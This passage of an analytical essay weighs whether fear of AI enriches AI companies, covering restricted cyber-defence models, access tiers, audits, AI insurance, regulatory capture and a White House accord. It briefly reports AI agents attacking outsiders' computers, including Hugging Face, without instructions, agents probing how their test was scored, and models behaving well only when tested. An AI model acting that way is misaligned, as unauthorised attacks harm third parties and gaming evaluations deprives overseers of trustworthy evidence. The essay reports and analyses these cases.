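| A researcher with no stake gives a warning | 60% | 20% | 3 | 13.6% |
| A particular employee resigns at great cost to give a warning | 10% | 2% | 5 | 20.8% |
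| An AI investor says there is nothing to fear | 70% | 90% | 0.78 | 3.9% |

The figure for the employee applies only if the listener picked her out beforehand. Among thousands of staff, a few will probably resign in alarm whether or not the danger is serious, so the ratio should be lower for a resignation that makes the news.

If Amodei and the three executives who endorsed his essay reached their views separately, the listener should multiply the four ratios of 1.5 together, which raises her estimate to 21 percent. If the three were only repeating him, like most of the people who spoke up beside the waste dump, her estimate should stay at 7.3 percent.

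Even if an executive would always warn of danger, his warning leaves the estimated chance of serious danger at 5 percent. The estimate falls only if he is more likely to warn and keep building when the danger is not serious than when it is. Some critics seem to assume this when they argue that anyone who really feared AI would stop building it. If executives would both warn and keep building 30 percent of the time when the danger is serious, and 40 percent of the time when it is not, the estimate falls to 3.8 percent. Anthropic's argument that others would build powerful AI anyway is a reason to reject those figures, because someone who feared AI and believed the argument might keep building too.

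Amodei told CBS News in November 2025 that people could already verify some of his claims, while others would depend on the future (*Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*). According to the Hindustan Times article about making AI safer, warnings have increased in line with the risk, because AI systems from several companies have now attacked outsiders' computers without instructions. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, also accidentally launched such an attack during a test. The institute has no shares to sell, and although its budget depends on people taking AI risk seriously, an accidental attack was unlikely to help protect that budget.

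## The market for protection against AI

Software that can find security flaws can also help defenders fix them, so an AI company can sell defenders the same skill it fears attackers will use. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company would not release it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the programme that offered the model to defenders instead. Eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, could use it to search their own software for flaws, as could more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software.

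Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in free use of the model. After that, they would pay $25 per million tokens (words or parts of words) of input and $125 per million of output. By June the programme had about 200 partners (Tolomia, *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*, 2026). The newcomers included power, water and healthcare companies. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also had access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

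OpenAI introduced a rival programme, Daybreak, in May and later split it into two tiers, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is*. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders a general model with safeguards adjusted for their work, and Daybreak Red gives them a specialised cybersecurity model with almost no safeguards. In September, OpenAI reported 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces and promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, 2026). Water and electricity companies, local governments and small banks get priority, and OpenAI wants them to use the subsidised access within six months.

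These sums don't show how big the market is, because each company valued its gift at its own prices. At Anthropic's prices, $100 million would pay for Mythos Preview to read 4 trillion tokens, but the computing may cost Anthropic far less. A subsidy can also win customers. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* points out that the money puts OpenAI's models inside the systems that run water treatment and regional banking. A utility that builds its defences around those models may find it hard to stop using them when the six months end.

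### Who gets access

Anthropic replaced its original arrangements in October with three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
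| Red Team Access | Authorised practice attacks and the tools for them | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

The US government helps Anthropic review every application for Specialized Access. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw anyone's access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A security firm that wants Red Team Access needs a recognised credential, such as a testing accreditation or recent credit for discovering a flaw. Without one, it must have been in business for at least a year and employ at least two testers with certificates in offensive security. These rules keep out some honest newcomers as well as criminals who have only just set up a company.

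Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the latest restricted model at $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, 68 percent less than Mythos Preview. It also explains that Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which anyone can buy. Fable has safeguards that block or limit dangerous work, so an approved Mythos customer is mainly getting permission to use abilities that the public version already has. Such permission can make a large difference. In a comparison reported by CyberScoop, GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's general models, completed 1.5 percent of requests, while its cybersecurity counterpart completed 95 percent.

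An institution that can grant this permission has influence because it controls who may act. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. No law gave the company this role, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* notes that no regulator forced it to restrict the model. Security companies now compete partly on which models they can get. But Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks work with both Anthropic and OpenAI, which gives them some protection if either raises its prices or turns them away.

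### The bomb shelter

On the Core Memory podcast in April, Sam Altman accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing." Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* quotes his version of the sales pitch: "We have built a bomb. We were about to drop it on your head." In his version, Anthropic then offers a bomb shelter for $100 million, but only to customers it has picked. Altman conceded some safety concerns were legitimate, but he thought fear was the most effective way for a small group to justify keeping AI to itself.

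In his joke the customers paid, but at the launch Anthropic was giving away up to $100 million of use. His point about choosing customers was fair, but it soon applied to OpenAI as well. OpenAI's Daybreak opened the following month with its own approval process. In September OpenAI warned that AI-enabled attacks would become "far more widespread and sophisticated" within months, and offered defenders its models in the same announcement.

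Anthropic justified restricting Mythos by arguing that similar abilities would soon spread to people who would use them carelessly or maliciously, and that defenders needed a head start. In an August post quoted by Fortune (2026), Amodei dismissed broader complaints about "messaging and marketing" and wrote that a more accurate criticism of AI companies was that they had not yet delivered the benefits they promised. His reply answers a charge of bad priorities better than a charge of exaggeration, which depends on what the model can do.

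Several security experts thought Anthropic had exaggerated. Ta Nea's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek newspaper report, collected their objections within a week of the announcement. Marcus Hutchins, who helped stop the 2017 WannaCry attack, said Anthropic had spent nearly $20,000 to find a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with about 0.1 percent of the market, and that the flaw could not be exploited. Anthropic says the flaw let an attacker remotely crash any machine running OpenBSD. These claims can both be true if Hutchins meant that nobody could use the flaw to take control of a machine.

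Another criticism concerned a test on part of the Firefox browser. Mythos produced a fully working attack in 72.4 percent of attempts, but the rate fell to about 4 percent without two flaws that were unusually easy to exploit. Anthropic also claimed to have found "thousands" of serious flaws, but people had reviewed only about 198 findings by then.

The security company AISLE tested whether other models could match Mythos. It gave eight freely downloadable models the code containing a FreeBSD operating system flaw that Anthropic had showcased, and all eight found the flaw. The smallest model costs 11 cents per million tokens. But AISLE had already picked out the relevant code, which made the task much easier than searching an entire operating system for an unknown flaw. The test shows that cheap, widely available models had part of Mythos's skill, but not that they could have replaced it.

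In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Gary Marcus complained that Anthropic soon added guardrails to the supposedly dangerous model and sold it to anyone who could pay. He is right that the company profited from the public as well as from approved defenders. But whether it had exaggerated the danger depends on how well the guardrails work, since a model can be dangerous without them and safe enough to sell with them.

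### Tilly's test

A personal blog post, Planet Earth and Beyond's *Claude Mythos Probably Isn't What You Think It Is*, asks whether Mythos is a "protection racket". Under Tilly's test, the answer depends on whether the danger is real and how much the protector controls it.

The danger is real, though its size is uncertain. The maintainers of OpenBSD, Linux and the video software FFmpeg have fixed the flaws that Anthropic described and reported to them. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July is stronger evidence, because the victim noticed the attack and so nobody had to rely on an AI company's claim that it happened.

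Each AI company has a great deal of control over the danger from its own models, because it decides who can use them, which requests they refuse, and how securely it stores them. It has no control over its rivals' models or models that people have already downloaded. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* predicts that cheap models with strong hacking skills are "around the corner". If so, a water company would still need protection even if Anthropic closed tomorrow. This differs from a protection racket, in which a shopkeeper is safe once the gangster leaves town.

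The companies still help hasten the danger. Rivals see from each new model what is possible and have a reason to catch up, much as one king's army led his neighbours to raise their own. Anthropic can therefore truthfully say that others will soon have the same abilities, but its own work is one reason they will.

OpenAI looks more like a racketeer in one respect, because its own agents carried out the July attack. OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network*, which lists security products that use its models, includes one from Abnormal under the heading "Detect & Contain Rogue AI in the Cloud". Abnormal's customers indirectly pay OpenAI for help against a kind of danger that OpenAI itself has produced. The attack was an accident, and OpenAI has not threatened anyone with another. But customers have good reason to ask whether OpenAI should pay for more of this protection itself.

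Glasswing also protects people who never pay for it. Once the maintainers of OpenBSD fix a flaw, everyone who installs the update is safer, whereas a gangster who sells protection spares only those who pay him. But outsiders have to wait, and a firm without access may learn of a flaw later than its competitors.

Records of real attacks would help to show how much control Anthropic and OpenAI have over the danger they sell protection against. If criminals mostly use downloadable models, the danger comes largely from elsewhere. The two companies are selling protection against their own failures if criminals mostly get round the safeguards on Claude and ChatGPT.

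### Audits and the law

A law can lead companies to buy protection against AI even if they don't fear it, just as lenders make building owners buy terrorism insurance. Some of the new demand is for audits, in which outsiders check an AI company's models or safety procedures. Legislators have taken up audits in California's SB 813 and AB 1405 and in Illinois's SB 315. Of the two California bills, only SB 813 would itself give developers a reason to seek an audit.

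California bill SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, relied on developers' fear of lawsuits. The state's attorney general would approve private organisations to certify AI models, and each organisation would write its own plan for judging whether a developer had done enough to prevent harm. Certification would be voluntary, but a developer sued over an injury or damaged property could use its certificate as a defence.

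A certificate could be very valuable to a company that expects expensive lawsuits. Developers could also look for the most lenient certifier, since several could compete for their business. The attorney general could withdraw approval from a certifier that failed to do its job, but would have to discover the failure first. People harmed by a certified model might find it harder to win compensation, so they would bear part of the cost of a carelessly issued certificate.

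The 2025 text of AB 1405 would require auditors to enrol with a state agency and pay a fee before conducting any AI audit required by state law, starting on 1 January 2027. The public could report an auditor's misconduct through a state website, and an auditor could not take a job with a company within a year of auditing it. The bill would not itself require any company to have an audit, so the amount of business would depend on other laws. It would restrict jobs with clients more strictly than fees from them, so an auditor could still hope to be hired for a client's next audit.

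Evaluators who charge nothing can have conflicts of interest too. METR, one of the organisations that investigated the Hugging Face attack, does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations. But it often needs their permission to test a model before release, and a company may be slower to invite an evaluator whose last report embarrassed it. Epoch AI, a research organisation, used money from OpenAI to create FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, and OpenAI had access to most of the problems and answers. Epoch disclosed the funding only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score on the test. People reading the score had lacked a fact they needed to judge it, although none of this shows that OpenAI cheated.

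### Insurance

Ordinary business policies often covered harm from AI because they did not mention it, as they covered terrorism before 2001. Insurers have begun to exclude harm from AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, wrote optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley proposed a broader exclusion for claims arising from any actual or alleged use of AI.

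An insurer can want such an exclusion without believing that AI will cause extinction. Thousands of businesses may use the same model, so one fault could produce thousands of claims in a day, as a hurricane can. The insurer cannot work out how much capital it needs unless it knows how many of its customers depend on that model.

Specialist insurers sell some of the cover that the exclusions remove. Since 2018 the reinsurer Munich Re has offered policies that pay if an AI system performs worse than its supplier guaranteed. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began selling cover through Lloyd's of London for losses caused by the mistakes of AI tools such as chatbots. One such mistake led a Canadian tribunal in 2024 to order Air Canada to pay about 800 Canadian dollars to a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds. Small errors like this happen often enough for an insurer to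 count them and set a price.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, founded in the United States, combines a safety standard, audits against that standard, and insurance for companies that pass. The Hartford Steam Boiler company similarly combined inspection with insurance. The insurer loses money when a certified system fails, so it has a reason to write a good standard, but only for the kinds of losses its policy covers. The company also has ties to the industry it judges. Ben Mann, a founder of Anthropic, was an early investor.

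Insurers have no past AI catastrophes from which to estimate future losses. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) suggests having them use invented ones. One team would write detailed stories of disasters, and a separate team of insurance underwriters would estimate how likely each story was and how much it would cost. The teams would repeat the process as they learned more. American terrorism insurers already do part of this. In 2024 the Treasury asked them to estimate their losses from an imaginary radioactive car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta, with the wind speed specified.

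Carpenter and colleagues start from a model that insurers use for other catastrophes. The total loss over a period is the sum of the losses from each event:

total loss = Z1 + Z2 + … + ZN

N is the number of events, and each Z is the loss from one of them. Neither is known in advance, so an underwriter estimates how often events will happen and how large the losses tend to be. Suppose the writers invent two disasters. The underwriters expect an AI-assisted attack on hospitals once in 50 years, at a cost of $2 billion, and a longer failure of the power grid once in 200 years, at a cost of $20 billion:

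$2 billion / 50 + $20 billion / 200 = $140 million a year

An insurer that looked only at past losses would have put the figure at zero, because neither disaster has happened. If another underwriter thought the grid failure would happen only once in 2,000 years, the total would drop to $50 million. The method exposes such disagreements but doesn't settle them. It also misses any disaster the writers fail to imagine, although repeating the exercise should reduce the number missed.

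Carpenter and colleagues expect detailed stories to restrain exaggerated fears as well as complacency, because an underwriter who has to follow each step of a disaster may notice an implausible one. But the flight insurance experiment suggests that detail could exaggerate fears instead, since people offered more for protection when a specific cause came to mind. Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and underwriters to work independently, which should help. Underwriters could also price some scenarios in both short and detailed versions, which would be a stricter check. If they regularly gave the detailed versions higher probabilities, the added detail would be alarming them without informing them.

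The proposal could also bring money and authority to whoever writes the stories. Carpenter acknowledges research support from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, whose parent organisation has given large sums to AI safety work. The paper says it does not aim to promote insurance for its own sake, and its method could produce low estimates as well as high ones.

### What buyers can check

Customers can judge some of Glasswing's results better than they can judge most protection against rare dangers, where years without an incident are almost no evidence that the protection works. If Mythos reports a flaw, an engineer can run the attack on a test machine, watch the machine crash, install a fix and run the attack again. But she can't directly see how many flaws the model missed.

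Two competing tools can give a rough estimate of how many flaws in a program remain unfound. Suppose Anthropic's model finds 40 flaws and OpenAI's finds 30, and 20 flaws are on both lists. OpenAI's model has then found half of the flaws on Anthropic's list. If it also found about half of all the flaws, the program has about 60. Together the models found 50, so about 10 remain. The real number is probably higher, because models trained in similar ways are likely to miss the same flaws.

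Published scores are less useful to buyers. Anthropic lists scores of 76.3 percent for Mythos 5.2 and 61 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber on a test called CyScenarioBench, but the two companies' scores come from different sets of tasks, according to a footnote. A buyer therefore can't tell from them which model is better. AI companies have also become more secretive. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much they disclose, fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 in a year, according to Axios.

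A company can prove some claims without helping attackers. For unfixed flaws, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes, which are short codes calculated from its descriptions of the flaws. Nobody can work out a description from its code or, in practice, write a different description that produces the same code. When Anthropic releases a description after a fix, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that the description hasn't changed. This shows that Anthropic had written the description by the time it published the code, but not that the flaw was serious.

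If outsiders ran the same tests on every product and published the results, buyers could compare them. These tests work best for skills such as finding flaws, where testers can plant flaws and count how many a model detects. They are less reliable as evidence that a model is safe. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to find out how their test was scored, and a model that can recognise a test might behave well only during the test.

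There is better evidence for changing who pays the auditor than for most other remedies. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this on polluting factories in Gujarat, India. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accuracy. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

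AI auditors could work under the same rules, with developers paying into a fund and a public body assigning the auditors, but some of the auditors' claims would be harder to check. The researchers in Gujarat could measure a chimney's emissions again, while an official has no instrument for rechecking a claim that a model will not escape human control. She can check whether the auditor ran the agreed tests and whether the company follows its written procedures. Auditors may therefore concentrate on those things, whether or not they matter most.

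Making auditors pay for their mistakes could help, but only if they have enough money. Suppose a thorough audit costs $400,000 to carry out and a careless one $100,000, and that carelessness adds 1 percentage point to the chance that the auditor will have to pay damages:

$300,000 / 0.01 = $30 million

If a careless audit saves a firm $300,000 but carries a 1% chance of having to pay damages, the damages must exceed $30 million before the firm expects to lose money by being careless. A firm with only $5 million can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is just $50,000. A law could require it to carry $30 million in insurance, which would give the insurer a reason to check the auditor's work. The requirement would also raise the price of audits and favour large firms. Liability would do little to prevent extinction, because nobody would be left to sue.

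## Who gains influence from rules on AI safety

Safety rules that raise costs for every AI developer can still benefit the largest ones if they hurt smaller rivals more. Stigler gave a general reason to expect this in *The theory of economic regulation*, where he treated the state's power to compel people as a resource that industries try to use. Economists associate his article with regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase in it.

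### Stigler's theory

Stigler thought that an industry would usually rather have protection from new competitors than money. Four companies sharing a subsidy of $1 billion a year would get $250 million each, but only $50 million each if the money attracted 16 more companies. A licence that newcomers can't get avoids this problem. One of his examples was the American airline regulator, which had not approved any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

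Voters put up with such rules partly because each voter loses so little. Stigler estimated that limits on oil imports cost Americans at least $5 billion a year, or about $25 per person. Few people would take the trouble to investigate a loss that small, while a refining company had a great deal to gain by lobbying.

He tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from the railways. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the country, limits were looser where farmers had more trucks and where the average rail journey was longer, since trucks competed less well over long distances. But they were also looser where the roads were better, as we would expect if legislators only wanted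 to protect the roads.

A reassessment in ProMarket fifty years later listed overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. The economist Sam Peltzman defends a milder version of its argument, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). He accepts that a rule can make people safer on balance and still weaken competition. Large drug companies can more easily afford the trials that American regulators require than small ones can, and Peltzman believes that the cost of the 2010 Dodd-Frank banking rules drove out many smaller banks. The number of American banks had already been falling for about 25 years before those rules, so they can't explain the whole decline.

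*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) predicts more regulatory capture in industries where technology changes quickly, companies know more than their regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. AI fits this description well. A captured government may also regulate too little. The 17 experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* worried mainly that companies would use their influence to get weak rules, lopsided rules or no rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports, and disputes, OpenAI's argument that even modest compliance requirements could "undermine our national security".

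### A fixed cost and a threshold

Suppose a safety law costs every AI developer $5 million a year for tests, lawyers and paperwork. That is 5 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $100 million, but 0.01 percent for one that takes in $50 billion. If both made a 10 percent profit before the law, it halves the small company's profit and cuts the large one's by 0.1 percent. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that large firms can afford compliance teams, while smaller ones have to pay consultants or learn the work from scratch.

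California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks only if it has trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Companies with less revenue that train models this large have lighter duties, such as reporting serious incidents. The table shows how a $500 million exemption would change the burden of the imaginary $5 million law.

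| Yearly revenue | Share of revenue, no exemption | Share of revenue, with exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 5% | 0% |
| $400 million | 1.25% | 0% |
| $600 million | 0.83% | 0.83% |
| $50 billion | 0.01% | 0.01% |

With the exemption, the burden is heaviest for a company whose revenue has just passed the limit. It spends nearly 1 percent of its revenue on compliance, about a hundred times the leader's share. A company whose revenue grows from $490 million to $510 million would spend a quarter of the increase on compliance. So the exemption protects start-ups, but the law still slightly hinders a company that is beginning to challenge the leaders.

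The European Union's AI Act relies mainly on computing power. Since August 2025 it has put extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 calculations, whatever their developers earn. To see what this means in money, suppose a chip does 400 trillion useful calculations a second and rents for $2 an hour:

10^25 / 400 trillion = 25 billion seconds ≈ 6.9 million hours ≈ $14 million

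Training a model at California's limit of 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million, ten times as much as at the European limit. A $5 million compliance bill would add 36 percent to the cost of training at the European limit, but less than 4 percent at the Californian one. As computing gets cheaper, smaller companies will cross both limits unless legislators raise them.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) concedes that thresholds are imperfect because they draw sharp lines where most risks vary continuously. A model just below the line can be more dangerous than one above it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) accepts this criticism but argues that computing power and cost may be the only workable measures until governments can evaluate the risks themselves. It says that using these measures to decide who must register a model would do little harm, but that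 using them to decide who may release one requires more care.

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) warns that high compliance costs could force companies that adapt other developers' models out of the market or prevent new ones from entering. Exempting most of these companies would avoid this but leave some of the risks unregulated, since someone who modifies a model may accidentally disable its safety features.

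A common audit fund that charged developers in proportion to their revenue would avoid the fixed cost. At 0.1 percent, the company with $100 million in revenue would pay $100,000 and the one with $50 billion would pay $50 million.

Exemptions for small firms are consistent with Stigler's theory, since he noticed that politicians often favour small firms. Under the oil import limits, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4 percent of the oil they used, and the largest received 3.8 percent. But both SB 53 and the European rules put most of the work on the companies with the most to spend, which does little to protect those companies from competition.

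### The case that fear concentrates control

Licensing could keep competitors out much more than paperwork does. An agency that licensed advanced AI would decide who may build it, and would probably have to learn what counts as safe from the companies already building it. Its standards might then describe the leading companies' methods, and a newcomer with a different but equally safe method would have to prove its safety to an agency that had never seen that method.

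Limits on open-weight models could have a similar effect. The developer of such a model publishes its weights, the numbers learned in training, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. The developer can't withdraw it afterwards or stop people from removing its safeguards. A law that required every developer to be able to shut down its models would therefore ban open-weight models without mentioning them, and companies that sell access to closed models would lose some of their cheapest competitors.

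Competition law is another protection that safety measures could weaken. It normally forbids rivals from agreeing to produce less, because they could then charge more. If Anthropic and its competitors got the waiver Amodei wants and agreed to delay their next models, each could keep selling its current one without worrying that a competitor would soon release a better one. A narrow waiver could limit this advantage by covering only safety tests and delays, banning discussion of prices, and requiring a government official to attend the meetings.

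Some proposals would have a single organisation develop all of the most advanced AI. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed an international consortium that would be the only body in the world allowed to develop it. Competition between countries, as well as fear of AI, motivates such plans. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, so that the United States would be first to develop AI as capable as people.

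Matthew Petti argued in Reason in September 2026 that the AI safety movement is pushing the technology into the hands of an "unaccountable monopoly". He thinks a ban on uncontrolled research would leave the public ignorant of what AI can do and without the tools to defend itself against harmful uses. His main example is *AI 2027*, a pair of scenarios by Kokotajlo and others. In the happier one, the US government forces AI companies to merge under the president's control, and a benevolent AI ends up running a single world government. Kokotajlo and his colleagues presented this as a guess about what might happen and said they did not endorse many of the actions in it. The scenario is therefore weak evidence of what safety advocates want, though it does show that some of them can imagine a good outcome only after an enormous concentration of power.

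Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* also suggests that if safety groups convinced the US government that AI was the key to humanity's future and too dangerous for private companies, the government might well decide to build the technology itself.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly and remain under human control, like electricity. They oppose "nonproliferation", their term for attempts to limit how many people have powerful AI, such as export controls, licences and bans on open-weight models.

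Critics of limits on who may build capable AI models argue that the limits will not hold. Knowledge of how to build these models is already widespread and the cost keeps falling, so governments would need ever harsher measures to enforce the limits, while criminals could ignore the licences. They also expect the limits to leave fewer companies, with more of the economy running on the same few models. One flaw could then affect all of a model's users at once, as happened when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Only those companies' staff would have the access that much safety research requires.

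Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prepare society to withstand harm from AI, which they call resilience. They recommend measures that should help whether AI is ordinary or extraordinary, including protection for whistleblowers, mandatory reporting of harmful incidents, and help for defenders who want to use AI. They would also cautiously encourage open-weight models and competition between regulators. Petti might be content with that, but Narayanan and Kapoor admit that open models could make a superintelligent AI harder to control if their forecast is wrong.

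Regulating AI too little and regulating it too much are both hard mistakes to correct. Nobody can withdraw a dangerous model once thousands of people have downloaded it. An unnecessary licensing agency is easier to abolish in principle, but by then the companies it protected from competition would be rich and have good reason to defend it.

### Replies to the charge

The AI industry was concentrated before governments made many safety rules, because the most capable models are so expensive. If a safety law cost Anthropic $100 million a year, twenty times the figure in the example above, it would add 0.14 percent to the company's $70 billion computing bill. Lack of capital, rather than $5 million of paperwork, keeps out a newcomer that can't raise tens of billions of dollars. This argument applies to audits and reports, but not to a licence that an agency could refuse or a ban on publishing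 weights, because a company can't get past either by spending more.

Rules can also restrain the largest companies if the penalties are large enough. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for a violation, which is 0.002 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine the maker of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue, or $1.5 billion for the same company. Critics who fear that safety rules will entrench the leading companies have more reason to worry about laws with small, fixed maximum fines than about laws whose fines rise with revenue.

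Many people who study AI safety count concentrated power among the dangers. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how a small group that controlled advanced AI could seize a country, because it would no longer need soldiers and officials who might refuse orders. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) says that people who warn of existential risk push for centralised control. But the text it uses to represent that view, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also warns that whoever controls superintelligent AI would gain immense power for a time. The institute wants a worldwide way to halt AI development, which would stop the leading companies too.

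Public hostility to AI can hurt AI companies as well as help them. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, argue that the panic about AI is unusual because the industry's own leaders encourage it, and that protesters who treat AI as a single powerful force unintentionally strengthen those leaders. They base this on an analysis of language and earlier moral panics, and do not measure anyone's power. But their examples include temporary halts to the construction of data centres, which the companies badly need, in several cities, the state of New York and Thailand. Those decisions had more to do with electricity, water and land than with extinction, so they are weak evidence of what fear of extinction does.

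### Institutes, evaluators and funders

In April 2023 the British government set up a taskforce on advanced AI with an initial £100 million, and that November it turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. The institute has said its funding is £66 million a year. It often tests new models before their public release, and companies and journalists take its results seriously. But it depends on the companies' cooperation, because no British law requires them to hand over a model or lets the institute block one.

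The United States announced its own institute the same month, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Congress allowed it up to $10 million for 2024, and OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their models. The National Interest's *The Threat of “AI Safety” to American AI Leadership* complained that year that a well-funded safety lobby had brought about both institutes and shaped President Biden's executive order on AI.

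That lobby had one very large funder, Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), which distributes the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has supported much of the research on AI safety, and its money has sometimes brought it direct influence. In 2017 it granted OpenAI $30 million over three years, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. Karnofsky went to work for Anthropic in 2025.

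Open Philanthropy also helped start the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which pays for fellows to work on technology policy in Congress and federal agencies. Politico reported in 2023 that some of them worked on AI for important senators. The institute replied that it did not direct their work. A fellow can influence a bill without instructions, especially in an office where nobody else understands the subject. A funder who selects people with particular worries will therefore tend to spread those worries. But Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, IBM and Nvidia have used the same method, helping to pay for another group of congressional AI fellows through a scientific association.

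The R Street Institute, which favours free markets, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists in Yandle's story, who make a rule respectable while others profit from it. Some of these advocates may soon depend on the profits too. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away roughly $120 billion. If 1 percent of that went to AI safety groups, the groups would receive $1.2 billion from the founders of a company they are supposed to judge.

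Private evaluators have gained mostly access and deference. In 2024, METR received about $17 million through the Audacious Project, a group of donors. Two years later, OpenAI invited it to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Savage Minds' *Counterfeit Righteousness* notes that Amodei's plan for evaluators inside AI companies would give organisations such as METR authority to check whether the companies keep their safety commitments. METR would then have some control over what the companies do, but only as much as the companies or a future law allowed.

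The table compares these sums with Anthropic's $70 billion computing bill, which comes to about $8 million an hour. It also includes Leading the Future, the political fund that opposes strict regulation.

| Money | Amount | Time in which Anthropic would spend as much on computing |
|---|---|---|
| US institute, limit for 2024 | $10 million | 1 hour 15 minutes |
| METR's grant through the Audacious Project | $17 million | 2 hours |
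| Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for research on technical AI safety | $40 million | 5 hours |
| British institute, one year | £66 million (about $88 million) | 11 hours |
| Leading the Future, initial funds | More than $100 million | More than 12 hours |

A small organisation can have a large effect if politicians trust it, as METR's invitation to investigate OpenAI suggests. But the safety organisations remain much poorer than the companies they study, and anyone who claims that fear has made them powerful has to explain why. The British institute also competes for staff with those companies, which can offer shares as well as salaries.

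### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document commits the companies to four layers of protection. Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and prevent them from breaking into other systems, have an internal team check that this works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this.

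Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no one can enforce it in court, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The heads of Microsoft and Palantir attended the meeting without signing. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditors, as the factories in Gujarat did before the experiment there.

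The six companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which the government might later write into law. This arrangement resembles the regulatory capture that Stigler described. Companies that write the first draft of a law can require what they already do and leave out what would cost them most. They may also know more than anyone else about what works, which gives the government a reason to consult them unrelated to capture. Smaller developers and academics could check the draft for rules that benefit only the six companies, but the accord doesn't include them in the meetings.

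Five days later Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The force's stated purpose is to keep the United States ahead in AI while protecting Americans' interests. It has 120 days to write a report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), so the report is due at the start of February 2027. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* found nothing in the announcements that gave the force a role in enforcing the accord.

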